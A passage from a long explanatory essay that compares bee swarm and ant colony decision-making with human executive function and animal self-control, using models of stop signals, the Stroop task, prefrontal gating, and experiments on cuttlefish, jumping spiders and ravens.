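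A lead for either site grows if more than 4 per cent of scouts are uncommitted and shrinks if fewer are. Stop signals do not directly change the lead, because both groups lose the same number of scouts to them. But the signals return those scouts to the uncommitted pool, where the larger group recruits more of them.

With weak stop signals (β = 0.5), the swarm settles with 49 per cent of scouts on each site and 3 per cent uncommitted. If a few extra scouts join A, its lead fades. With stronger signals (β = 3), an evenly divided swarm would have 45 per cent on each site and 10 per cent uncommitted, so a small lead grows. The lead stops growing when the uncommitted share falls to 4 per cent, with 88 per cent of scouts on one site and 8 per cent on the other.

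The equations also show how strong the signals have to be for a lead to last. When a lead has settled, u is 0.04 and a + b is 0.96. Abandonment and recruitment then cancel in the first equation, which leaves ab = 0.2/β. The product of two shares that add up to 0.96 is largest, at 0.2304, when the shares are equal. The shares can therefore differ only if β is greater than 0.2/0.2304, or about 0.87.

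| Strength of stop signals (β) | Site that gets ahead | Other site | Uncommitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 49% (tie) | 49% (tie) | 1% |
| 0.5 | 49% (tie) | 49% (tie) | 3% |
| 1 | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| 3 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| 10 | 94% | 2% | 4% |

For sites of any value v above 1, the critical strength is 4v³/(v² − 1)². To choose between two poor sites of value 2, a swarm needs a β above 3.56. At β = 3, a swarm would therefore choose between two good sites but stay tied between two poor ones, with 23 per cent of its scouts free to look for something better. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, a swarm tied in this way waited until its scouts found a third, better site, then chose it. They suggest, based on the model rather than observation, that a swarm running out of time could signal more and so settle for a poor site.

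Stop signals break ties only if scouts aim them at scouts dancing for the rival site. When Seeley and colleagues modelled scouts who signalled to every dancer they met, equal sites stayed tied, because the larger group then lost more scouts than the smaller one. Strong signalling also raises the smallest difference in value that the swarm can reliably detect. With more than two sites, Reina and colleagues found that the signalling needed to break a tie grows with the square of the number of sites, but that too much signalling can commit the swarm to a worse site.

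The swarm's choice is close to Bayesian inference but not identical to it. In the best-known model of choosing between two options, a running total of the evidence rises or falls until it reaches a threshold. If the total is the log of the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses, this procedure achieves the best possible compromise between speed and accuracy. The swarm model behaves similarly, but Pais and colleagues present evidence that it falls short of that optimum. The experiments with nest boxes didn't vary how common good sites were, so they can't show whether a swarm has anything like a prior.

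### Giving a part and a whole the same problem

Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer (2010) point out in *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* that a single *Temnothorax* worker can make the choice of nest that the colony normally makes. An experimenter can therefore test an ant and a colony on the same task, which isn't possible with a liver cell and a person.

Ant colonies choose a site in a similar way to bee swarms. Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, describes how a worker who likes a site leads one nestmate to it, and the nestmate judges it for herself before leading another. Once enough ants have accepted the site, workers carry nestmates there instead of leading them, which is faster.

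Stephen Pratt and his student Susan Edwards tested whether ant colonies choose consistently. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, they offered 26 colonies a dark nest with a large entrance and a bright nest with a small one. The ants like darkness and small entrances, so each nest was better in one respect. They also added decoys, each worse than one of the two nests but not clearly worse than the other. For example, a decoy might be as dark as the dark nest but have an even larger entrance. A decoy should not change which of the two original nests a rational chooser prefers.

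In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) compared ant colonies with isolated ants. The isolated ants switched their preference when a decoy was present, while colonies given the same choice kept the same preference. Pooling many judgements cancels random errors, but the decoy pushed the ants in the same direction, so pooling alone can't explain the difference.

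A better explanation is that individual ants don't need to compare nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* (Robinson, Feinerman and Franks, 2014) discusses a simple rule under which an ant either accepts a nest and recruits others to it, or rejects it and keeps searching. This rule reproduces the choices of real colonies. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, a study of the ant *Myrmica kotokui*, shows how such yes-or-no decisions can add up to a collective preference. Suppose ten ants have standards from 1 to 10, and each accepts any nest that scores at least her standard. Four ants accept a nest that scores 4, and six accept a nest that scores 6. Only the ants with standards of 5 and 6 respond differently to the two nests. Two ants would also accept a decoy that scores 2, but its presence wouldn't change any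 ant's response to the other nests.

Dividing the work also helps when there are many options. Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, gave ants a choice of either two nests, one good and one poor, or eight, four of each. Lone ants did significantly worse with eight nests than with two. According to Science News, they chose a good nest only 50 per cent of the time with eight, which is no better than chance. Colonies did equally well with two and eight. Each ant in a colony visited only one or two of the eight nests, so no ant had to keep track of them all.

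But lone ants sometimes choose better than colonies. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, kept one nest dark and varied the brightness of the other. When the nests were almost equally dark, colonies chose the darker one more often than lone ants did. When the difference was large, lone ants did better, choosing correctly 90 per cent of the time in the easiest tasks, while colonies never did better than 80 per cent. Recruitment amplifies small differences between nests, which helps with hard choices, but it also amplifies chance errors. If many ants happen to find the bright nest early, they can reach a quorum there before the others have built up support for the dark one.

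*Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) cites earlier findings that lone ants take longer to move when two nests are similar, whereas colonies take less time. Directly comparing two similar nests should be slow. If a colony's members judge nests separately, they don't need to make that comparison, and two good nests give scouts more chances to find an acceptable one.

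These results count against the first step of the one-way argument, that a whole can use any ability its parts have. A *Temnothorax* worker can compare two nests, and does so very well in the easy task. The colony does worse, despite having many workers, because it makes little use of their ability to compare nests. To use it more, the colony would have to send each ant to more nests, and would then lose some of the advantage of dividing the work.

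Individual bees also have some power over the swarm. A scout that finds an excellent cavity can start the process that moves thousands of bees into it, without any model of how that process works. This differs from a tumour recruiting blood vessels because the scout and the swarm both benefit. Members that never change their minds could be more of a problem. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, a 2026 mathematical study, found that cross-inhibition, the mechanism behind stop signals, withstands both stubborn members and corrupted messages very well.

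### What an ant registers

When a colony moves to a new nest, an ant registers the quality of the one or two sites she has visited. She must also register, in some form, how many nestmates are at a site, because she starts carrying others there only when there are enough. She does not need to know that other sites exist. Takao Sasaki told Yong that the ants at a bad site have no information that a much better one exists.

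A bee who sends a stop signal apparently detects that the dancer is advertising a nest site other than the sender's own. The sender may know less when the signal is used in foraging. *Hive Minded* found that stop signals reduced dancing after food quality changed, although the bees who sent them probably did not individually know about the change. Most bees in a moving swarm are not scouts, and they prepare to leave when they hear the scouts' piping.

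Colonies can also respond to things that no member needs to measure. Colonies of the ant *Ooceraea biroi* evacuate their nest when the ground becomes too warm, and Gal and Kronauer (2022) found in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies* that larger colonies do so at higher temperatures. In their model, ants excite others nearby while the colony as a whole restrains them, and the balance shifts with colony size without any ant counting the others. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* describes ants manoeuvring a large load through a puzzle. Groups did much better than single ants because the group had a short-term memory that a single ant lacks.

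The computer scientist James Marshall, who helped build several of the swarm models, told Inside Science that the insects in a nest form one organism, much as cells form a body. The comparison is useful, but an ant's ignorance differs from a liver cell's. The cell could do nothing with the facts about an exam, whereas a *Temnothorax* worker who visited both nests could choose between them, so for this choice she mostly lacks information. Predicting the colony's choice doesn't require much information. In the easiest tasks, anyone who knew which nest was darker would be right up to 80 per cent of the time, even without knowing about recruitment or quorums. This is evidence against the claim that a part would have to use the whole's mechanisms to understand the whole.

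Even so, an ant with that information would not understand the colony. Choosing a nest requires her to represent nests, but nothing in these experiments suggests that she represents the colony as something that chooses. An animal can therefore do what its group does, sometimes better, without knowing that the group is doing it.

Swarms support the shared-mechanism reply better than single cells do. A swarm weighs noisy evidence, suppresses competing responses through stop signals and switches from choosing to moving when piping begins. Suppression and switching are two of the three abilities that psychologists assign to executive function, and in a swarm they result from encounters between bees, much as groups of neurons inhibit one another in models of the brain. However, a person's executive function can serve many different goals, including ones the person has just adopted. The stop signals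 and piping help a swarm find a home, and no swarm is known to have adopted a different goal.

The swarm's goal is also nearer than it looks, because the swarm only has to settle on a cavity within a few days. A good cavity helps the colony survive the next winter, which is months away, and a swarm that planned for winter would have a much more distant goal than an amoeba does. But the scouts only have to measure the cavity, because evolution has favoured scouts whose preferences led their colonies to homes in which they survived. Aunt Hillary can discuss whatever the Anteater brings up, whereas a biologist could learn from a real swarm's dances only where the sites are and how good the scouts think they are.

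## The human brain: what executive function adds

People can start a new task as soon as they are asked, and a bee swarm can't do anything comparable. A person asked to wink at every mention of a certain nonsense word, for example, needs no practice or reward to begin. *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (Miller and Cohen, 2001) uses a similar example to show that people can take on an almost unlimited number of tasks.

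This ability is the best reason to think that executive function makes people a different kind of agent. A music box and a player piano have similar parts, but the music box plays only the tune on its cylinder, while the piano plays whatever paper roll somebody loads. In cells, flatworms and swarms, the goal seems to be built into the mechanism, like the music box's tune. If executive function lets people take on new goals, somewhat as the piano takes new rolls, then people differ from cells in kind, even if the shared-mechanism reply is right about the parts.

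### What the tests measure

Psychologists usually divide executive function into several abilities. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) studied three of them. Shifting is moving between tasks, updating is replacing old information in working memory with new information, and inhibition is holding back a strong habitual response.

These abilities are hard to measure separately, because a test of control also tests whatever the person has to control. Someone may be slow to name the colour a word is printed in because their control is weak or because they recognise colours slowly. The team therefore gave 137 college students nine tasks, three for each ability, and estimated what each set of three had in common. In one of the shifting tasks, students alternated between adding 3 and subtracting 3.

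Scores on the individual tasks were only weakly correlated, with correlations from −0.05 to 0.34, according to *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* (Friedman and Robbins, 2021). The three underlying abilities were more closely related, with correlations from 0.42 for shifting and inhibition to 0.63 for updating and inhibition. A model with three related abilities fitted the data significantly better than either a model with one general ability or a model with three unrelated ones. But 137 students is a small sample for such estimates. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between updating and inhibition ran from 0.30 to 0.96, so these two could be nearly the same ability or quite different ones.

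The students also took more complicated tests, including the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and the rule changes from time to time. Students who were better at shifting kept using the old rule less often after it changed, but the standardised coefficient of 0.38 implies that shifting explained only about 14 per cent of the differences between students in how often they did this.

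Most people don't plan much when they solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move disks between pegs, although it is known as a test of planning. They make whichever move brings the disks closer to the final arrangement, and they struggle when the right move takes the disks further from it. Students who were better at inhibition needed fewer moves. This connects executive function with Watson's mark of agency, which is accepting a worse state now to reach a better one later. To do that, a person has to hold back the tempting move and also have some reason to expect the detour to help.

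Later studies revised the model. They found one common ability behind all nine tasks and separate abilities for shifting and updating, but none specific to inhibition. *Executive Functions and Impulsivity as Transdiagnostic Correlates of Psychopathology in Childhood* describes the common ability as forming goals, maintaining them and using them to influence what the mind is doing.

A more recent study suggests a less interesting explanation, that people who do well on tests of executive function may just take in information quickly. In *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information*, Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024) gave participants nine executive tasks and three very simple ones, such as judging whether two letters had the same name. They measured how fast evidence built up in each person's mind towards one of two answers, using the same running-total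 model that researchers compare with a swarm's choice of home. Speed on the simple tasks accounted for everything the nine executive tasks had in common.

The model behind this result fitted the data only moderately well. Löffler and colleagues also discuss newer tests that adjust their difficulty to each person. These do seem to measure a form of control distinct from speed, although those studies measured speed differently. A more basic limit is that differences between people can't reveal an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Nearly everybody has two kidneys, so the number of kidneys explains very few differences in health, but people still need kidneys. Better evidence about executive function comes from how the brain applies a goal and what happens when it fails to.

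### How a goal changes the response

Miller and Cohen propose that the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain, maintains a pattern of activity that represents the current goal. In their theory, this pattern sends *bias signals* to other brain areas, which guide activity along the pathways the task needs. They illustrate this with the Stroop task, in which a person has to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as GREEN in red ink. People are so practised at reading that "green" comes to mind first.

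In a 1990 computer model by Cohen and colleagues, one pathway leads from words to spoken responses and another from ink colours to the same responses. The word pathway is stronger because it was trained more. Each pathway has a control unit, which adds activity to the units in the middle of that pathway.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the word GREEN is printed in red ink. The ink gives the "red" unit in the colour pathway an activity of 2, and the word gives the "green" unit in the word pathway an activity of 4. Each unit passes on only the activity above 3. Without control, the colour pathway passes on nothing and the word pathway passes on 1, so the person says "green". When the person intends to name the colour, the control unit adds 3 to both units in the colour pathway. The "red" unit then has 5 and passes on 2, while the "green" unit in that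 pathway has 3 and passes on nothing. The word pathway still passes on only 1, so the person says "red".

| Goal | Stimulus | Support for "red" | Support for "green" | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | GREEN in red ink | 0 | 1 | "green" by 1 |
| Name the colour | GREEN in red ink | 2 | 1 | "red" by 1 |
| Name the colour | A row of Xs in red ink | 2 | 0 | "red" by 2 |
| Name the colour | RED in red ink | 3 | 0 | "red" by 3 |
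| Read the word | GREEN in red ink | 0 | 4 | "green" by 4 |

If smaller leads take longer to settle, the table matches experimental results. A conflicting word makes people slower and less accurate, and LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* notes that this affects colour naming in particular.

The control unit adds the same amount to "red" and "green", so it carries no information about the ink's colour. It can help only because the units pass on just the activity above the threshold. If they passed on all of it, "green" would still win, by 7 to 5. Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to someone who sets the switches on a railway. The trains run on tracks that don't pass through the operator.

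Nothing in the example suppresses the word pathway either. It passes on 1 unit whether or not the person is trying to name the colour, and "green" loses because "red" has more support. In Miller and Cohen's theory, inhibition likewise results from local competition between responses rather than from a separate command by the prefrontal cortex. This would explain why the revised model includes no ability specific to inhibition.

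A weak goal gives way to habit. In the Stroop example, if the control unit added less than 2, the person would read the word instead of naming the colour. Miller and Cohen describe a visitor to England who has to look right before crossing the street. Bias signals support looking right as long as the visitor keeps England in mind, but if the visitor forgets for a moment, the habit of looking left returns. With enough practice, looking right no longer needs this support. Naming the colour wouldn't need it either if practice raised the strength of the colour signal from 2 to 5. Executive function is therefore most important for tasks that are new or that conflict with a habit.

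### People who know what to do but don't do it

The neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with head injuries affecting the prefrontal region in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two of them also did well on various tests of frontal lobe function. But they had severe difficulty organising several simple tasks over 15 to 30 minutes. One test was a set of shopping errands, with rules such as spending as little as possible. The patients typically spent too long on one task and neglected the others.

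Shallice and Burgess argued that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something in the situation reminded them. Poor memory or motivation did not explain the problem. Most laboratory tests wouldn't detect it, because the examiner tells the person when to start and stop each task. *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* found that a simpler set of errands distinguished neurological patients from healthy people even after allowing for IQ.

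The MIT Press Reader's *A Tale About the Frontal Lobes as Told by a Neurologist* gives an even clearer example. A patient with frontal damage had a condition that required him to limit his water intake. Staff told him not to drink any water and not to go near the water fountain. Within minutes he was drinking from it. When they asked what they had just told him, he repeated the instruction correctly.

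These cases bear on the third premise of the argument from cells, that whatever lacks both long-range goals and Bayesian prediction cannot understand an agent. The man at the fountain could represent a rule without being able to follow it. Similarly, a patient who can't organise a morning's shopping may still understand that the shopkeeper wants to sell bread. Neither account reports a test of this, but the patients' normal language and intelligence make it likely. If so, someone can understand another agent's goals while unable to pursue distant goals of their own. However, the patients had spent years pursuing goals before their injuries, so their cases can't show whether someone who had never done so could learn what a goal is.

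Executive function is also not the same as the frontal lobes. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with damage to the right frontal lobe whose test results were generally normal and who reported no problems in his family life or at work over the next nine years. Conversely, Miyake and colleagues point out that damage elsewhere in the brain can severely impair performance on executive tests.

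### What controls the controller

In the Stroop model, something has to switch on the right control unit. In a laboratory the experimenter's instructions do this, but in daily life people usually have to do it themselves. If a second controller in the brain chose which unit to switch on, a third would have to control the second, and so on without end. Psychologists call such an imaginary controller a *homunculus*, or little man, because it amounts to explaining a person's decisions by putting another person inside the head.

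Miller and Cohen try to explain control without a homunculus. The prefrontal cortex has to keep its current goal despite distractions, but replace it when circumstances change. They suggest that a gate controls what gets in, and that the gate learns from experience when to open. The signal that opens it may be dopamine, a chemical that certain cells deep in the brain release in bursts when something unexpected predicts a reward. For example, a person who notices a $20 bill on the ground while walking to work has to put aside the goal of getting to work long enough to pick it up. The burst of dopamine could open the gate to the new goal. If the result is good, dopamine could also strengthen the connections that opened the gate, making it more likely to open in similar situations.

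A hypothetical task shows how a gate could learn this without understanding anything. In each trial, an instruction arrives first and then a distraction. Anything that arrives while the gate is open replaces whatever was in memory. The trial ends with a question that has two possible answers. The system always answers correctly if the instruction is still in memory, and otherwise it guesses.

| Gate at the instruction | Gate at the distraction | In memory at the end | Correct answers |
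| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Closed | The instruction | 100% |
| Open | Open | The distraction | 50% |
| Closed | Open | The distraction | 50% |
| Closed | Closed | Nothing | 50% |

Suppose the gate at first opens at random half the time. Opening for the instruction leads to a correct answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for staying closed. Staying closed for the distraction has the same advantage over opening. If every success makes the gate settings that preceded it more likely, the gate will gradually learn to let in instructions and keep out distractions. Progress on either task makes the other easier to learn. Once the gate stays closed for nine distractions out of ten, opening for the instruction leads to a correct answer 95 per cent of the time.

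Nothing in this system represents the whole task. The regress ends with a reward signal and a rule for strengthening connections, neither of which needs a controller. This supports the shared-mechanism reply, since simulated gene networks can also acquire new responses without a controller.

Experiments on marmosets, which are small monkeys, fit the idea that dopamine affects the balance between keeping a goal and changing it. Friedman and Robbins cite a study in which marmosets that lost dopamine from the prefrontal cortex became worse at remembering a location over a delay, but better at shifting their attention to a new feature of what they saw. A monkey that holds on to information less firmly might well find it easier to shift its attention.

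The learned gate explains how a brain could switch goals without a homunculus, but only part of how it could form new ones. The gate needs many trials to learn, whereas a person can follow the instruction about the nonsense word straight away. It also chooses only among goals the brain can already represent. Miller and Cohen doubt that the prefrontal cortex could contain a ready-made pattern for every possible task, so the brain presumably builds new goals by combining familiar elements, such as winking and listening for a word. In 2001 they also saw an open problem in how the brain replaces one part of a plan while keeping another, as when a chess player changes the next move but not the strategy. They mention models in which the prefrontal cortex does this together with the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex.

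### Pyramids and networks

The philosophers William Bechtel and Linus Huang argue in *Philosophy of Neuroscience* that the brain has no chief executive, which does not follow merely from its having no homunculus. They contrast a pyramid of control with what they call a heterarchical network. In a pyramid, such as an army, information goes up through the ranks and commands come down from a single commander. In a heterarchical network, controllers influence one another in all directions, and none of them is at the top.

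They think the brain is a network of this second kind. For example, separate parts of the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, regulate eating, sleep and the body clock. The cortex can't reset the body clock directly, but it can get the person to go out into daylight, which resets it. The way brains evolved also makes a neat pyramid unlikely. Evolution keeps new connections that help the animal, wherever they are in the brain, much as programmers patch old software without redesigning it.

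The prefrontal cortex itself might still be organized as a hierarchy. Friedman and Robbins describe a theory in which its rear part responds to what the senses detect, its middle part applies rules that depend on the situation, and its front part handles the most abstract plans. That theory would put the front at the top. But when researchers used magnetic pulses to make parts of the region temporarily less excitable, the results suggested that the middle part combines the different influences.

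Without a commander, a brain needs some other way to avoid pursuing several actions at once. Bechtel and Huang suggest that the basal ganglia work somewhat like an election, in which many brain areas support or oppose an action and the stronger side wins. Elections can be more accurate than the individual voters. If three voters are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time, and with five such voters it is right 94.2 per cent of the time. But three brain areas relying on the same misleading signal would do no better than one. The ants that chose nests in the presence of decoys had the same problem, because the decoys biased them all in the same direction.

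Voting could explain how a brain chooses an action, but it explains less well how the brain keeps to the same aim from one choice to the next. Miller and Cohen's bias signals could help explain this, because a goal that stays active in the prefrontal cortex could influence many voters at once throughout a long series of votes. The prefrontal cortex would then strongly influence the election without being in charge of it. *Agency* (2024) reaches a similar compromise by describing a hierarchy in which higher control systems set targets for lower ones, but treating the self at the top as a discussion among several modules, not a separate commander.

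Whether one region commands the rest of the brain affects how much any single part could understand. If the brain were organized as a pyramid, the small region at the top would need all the important information, so it might understand the whole person. In a network, that understanding would more likely depend on many regions working together. The brain as a whole can still understand the person, but we can't assume that any small part does.

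Even so, we can understand a person without a complete account of their brain. If a friend expects rain and wants to stay dry, we can predict that she will bring an umbrella without knowing anything about her neurons. Bechtel and Huang retell a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in which people first explain one another's behaviour by supposing that others have thoughts, and only later learn to report their own. Sellars used the story, which he did not offer as history, to show that such reports need not describe what is happening inside the person. Even if they don't, explaining behaviour by thoughts often works, and such explanations are far simpler than a brain. This is further evidence that understanding a whole doesn't require using its mechanisms.

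### Whether a mind consists of smaller agents

Kulveit thinks a theory of composite agents should cover cases such as a mind and its conflicting desires, and Ngo treats every agent as a coalition. On this view, a person is made up of smaller agents, or *subagents*, much as a firm is made up of employees.

The opposing view is that a person is a single agent that switches between goals. The wish to go to sleep and the wish to watch another episode can compete intensely at the same moment, but neither makes plans. Planning requires many of the higher brain areas to work together, and they can make only one plan at a time. Which goal they plan for depends on how rewarding it seems, given the person's current situation and needs.

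Suppose someone who is trying to save money orders a pizza quickly, before thinking about the price. It looks as if the wish for pizza has outwitted the wish to save. A defender of the single-agent view can answer that the person has learned to associate ordering quickly with getting pizza, and hesitating with guilt and no pizza. If the trick is more elaborate, the whole person may have thought of it earlier, while wanting pizza, and then forgotten it. People who favour subagents reply that much complex processing happens outside awareness. They also point to self-deception, such as seeking status while sincerely denying it, which can seem too well organised to be a set of simple associations.

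One way to test this would be to block the usual route, for example by having the person delete the ordering app. If they only keep reaching for the phone, the cause is probably a habit. A subagent should be able to find a new route, perhaps by making the person feel like taking a walk that happens to pass the pizzeria. It would be hard to rule out that the person planned the walk consciously, since people often forget or misreport their reasons.

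The single-agent view makes a person less like a firm, because a firm's employees can each make long-term plans and a desire, such as a wish for pizza, can't. A theory that applied in the same form to minds and firms would have to allow for parts with very different abilities. It would also be risky to infer what employees can understand about a firm from what a desire can represent about a person, since an employee may know a good deal about the firm's strategy, while the wish for pizza doesn't represent the person's career.

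Neither view supports the one-way claim. Hunger can't plan a trip to the supermarket, but it can make a person plan one, much as a tumour can make nerves grow.

### Longer horizons and new goals

Executive function can therefore consist of ordinary parts and still give people abilities that cells and swarms are not known to have. One is pursuing goals over a very long time, such as saving for retirement. Keeping a goal continuously active in the brain would not be enough for that. If an active goal had a 99 per cent chance of surviving each minute, half of all such goals would be gone after 69 minutes. At 99.9 per cent, half would be gone after eleven and a half hours.

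People can pursue such goals because they can stop thinking about them and return to them later. Shallice and Burgess's patients seem to have lost this ability. Miller and Cohen suggest that planning may depend on interaction between the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, which stores memories of particular events. If so, pursuing a long-term goal requires remembering the right thing at the right time, perhaps with the help of a diary. Trying out a plan in advance also helps. According to *Agency*, people do this by simulating actions with the same neural systems they would use to carry them out.

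The other ability is adopting new goals. A long-range goal counts as new if it is a target that evolution did not fix in advance, even though evolution built the reward signals that trained the brain to adopt it. For example, evolution may explain why people enjoy approval, but it did not fix anyone's goal of restoring a particular steam engine over twenty years. It much more directly fixed the targets that cells are known to defend.

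These two abilities let a person make it a goal to understand a larger whole, although neither is the same as understanding. An employee who doesn't know why the firm bought a rival can decide to find out, learn accounting, interview former directors and keep at it for five years, whereas a liver cell can't begin such an investigation. The employee's investigation could overcome a lack of information, and it could reduce a lack of capacity if the employee took notes and worked through the contracts one at a time. It would not remove a barrier of principle, if there is one.

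## Other animals: planning and self-control without a human brain

Ravens, cuttlefish and some spiders pass several tests of executive function, which counts against the idea that executive function makes people a different kind of agent. How strongly it counts depends on the test, because stopping a movement demands less than keeping a goal in mind, and neither amounts to preparing for a future need. Researchers have used "self-control" for more than one of these abilities.

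### Tomasello's four kinds of agent

In *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2024) proposes an order in which such abilities evolved in the lineage leading to humans. His theory starts with a control system that works like a thermostat and adds tiers that supervise it.

| Kind of agent | First to have it | Living model | What it can decide |
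| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Lizards | Whether to act or not |
| Intentional | Early mammals | Squirrels | Which of several imagined actions to take |
| Rational | Early great apes | Chimpanzees | Whether an earlier decision was right |
| Socially normative | Early humans | People | What to do together, and what partners owe each other |

The *executive tier*, which lizards lack in this theory, monitors and controls action and attention. An animal with this tier can imagine two actions and their likely results, then pick one and suppress the other before it moves. The *metacognitive tier* monitors and controls the executive tier, letting an animal reconsider the belief behind a choice.

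Tomasello's evidence that apes can do this comes from an experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues (2022). Apes saw where the best food was and chose that place, but did not get the food. They then got evidence that the best food might be somewhere else, and many looked into the first place again. Five-year-old children also checked again, but three-year-olds did not. When the contrary evidence was that a peer had chosen differently, even three-year-olds checked again, but the apes did not.

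Tomasello thinks children acquire the tiers in the same order. An eight-month-old who has found a toy under cloth A will often search there again after watching someone put it under cloth B. Infants stop making this "A-not-B" error at about 11 months, which he takes as a sign that the executive tier has appeared.

### Inhibition in 36 species

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 567 animals of 36 species. According to *The comparative science of “self-control”*, in one test the animals learned that food was always in one place, then saw it moved to another. In a second test, they learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent one and counted an error if an animal reached straight for the food and hit the wall. The species with the largest brains did best, and the size of a species' social groups made little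 difference.

*Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014) reports that squirrels and gerbils tended to return to the cup where they had first found food. Tomasello's model of an intentional agent is a squirrel, but by the standard he applies to infants, the squirrel has no executive tier.

In a 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance on the A-not-B test. The other mammals and the birds seemed to keep choosing the first cup, as they would from habit, rather than choosing at random. But the bird data came from only three species, too few to show that birds in general lack inhibition.

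*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds do as well as great apes on the cylinder test, despite having much smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports the same of a small songbird. Inhibition therefore can't depend on brain volume in general. MacLean's team also linked success to a varied diet, but *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites pheasants that showed the opposite relation.

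Both tests show that an animal can hold back a practised or tempting movement. *The comparative science of “self-control”* objects that neither test makes the animal give up one reward for a better one, so the results reveal little about how that harder ability evolved. The tests also don't require the animal to plan or to keep a goal in mind for long.

### Cuttlefish that wait for better food

Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, made cuttlefish choose between two rewards. One chamber offered a less preferred food at once, and the other held a preferred food behind a door that opened only after a delay. If the animal approached one chamber, the researchers removed the food from the other. The longest delay that each of the six participating juveniles waited through ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Two others refused to take part,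 according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*.

Watson's mark of agency is giving up a short-term gain for a larger one because of something learned through experience. The cuttlefish meet it, because they had learned that the door would open. Those that waited longer were also better at learning which of two signs meant food and then learning the opposite, though six animals are very few for this comparison.

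Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'* describes cuttlefish sitting at the bottom of the tank, looking at both foods, and sometimes turning away from the one they could eat immediately. The experiment therefore shows that cuttlefish can inhibit a response and keep a goal for a minute or two. Because they already wanted the food they were waiting for and could see it the whole time, the experiment is not evidence that they plan for future needs.

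### Spiders that lose sight of their prey

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunts other spiders, often by a roundabout route. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, review an experiment in which each spider could see two boxes from the top of a tower. One box held lures made from prey spiders, and the other held pieces of leaf. A separate raised walkway led to each box. Water surrounded the apparatus, and *Portia* avoids getting wet. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down, walk directly away from the lures and find the start of the right walkway. The experimenters removed the lures and leaves once the spider had left the top of the tower, so it could no longer use the sight of them to steer.

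Of 266 spiders, 251 chose the correct walkway. Each spider had one trial and no training, so Cross and colleagues call the ability innate. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that similar experiments with 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders also found more correct choices than expected by chance.

The spiders kept the goal of reaching their prey after losing sight of it, and walked away from the prey to get there. They may not have remembered the whole route. While climbing down they seemed intent on the start of the correct path, and a spider that remembered only that spot could have followed the walkway from there. The spiders also did not plan for a future need, since catching prey was an evolved goal that they were already pursuing.

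Choosing between two routes before setting out is the kind of decision Tomasello's executive tier is meant to explain, yet spiders do it with brains that probably have no more than tens of thousands of neurons, compared with about 85 billion in a human brain. Tomasello could reply that the theory covers only the line leading to people, and that spiders evolved something similar separately. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* argues instead for a common origin. Either answer is consistent with the shared-mechanism reply, which requires only that the mechanisms occur without human executive function.

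### Ravens that save a tool

Ravens don't normally use tools in the wild, and nobody has seen them barter there. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath taught hand-raised ravens to do both. The birds learned to open a box of food with a stone of the right size, and to trade a token, a bottle cap, to an experimenter for food. Five ravens took part, four in each task.

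In the first experiment, a raven chose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the experimenter appeared 15 minutes later in a different place. Three birds did both tasks, which made eight first trials in all, and the ravens picked the useful object in every one. Guessing would produce that result about once in 65,000 attempts. Over all trials with the stone, they chose and used it 79 per cent of the time. With a delay of 17 hours, the success rate was 89 per cent for the stone and 96 per cent for the token.

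In another experiment, the researchers used the 15-minute delay and added a small piece of food to the tray. The ravens always took the food when there was no useful object, but they chose the stone or token over it in about 73 per cent of trials, even though the object would get them better food only after the wait. They chose the object every time when they could use it immediately. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the ravens must have taken the future into account, because a delay should not make an object less attractive if it is valued only for itself.

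### Whether learning alone could do it

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, answers that the useful object could simply have become attractive in training. Lind's model stores a value for each situation and for each action in it. After every step, both change by the same rule:

change in value = α × (u + w − current value)

Here u is the inborn value of whatever comes next, w is its learned value, and α is the learning rate. Because of w, value can spread backwards from food to things that only lead to food.

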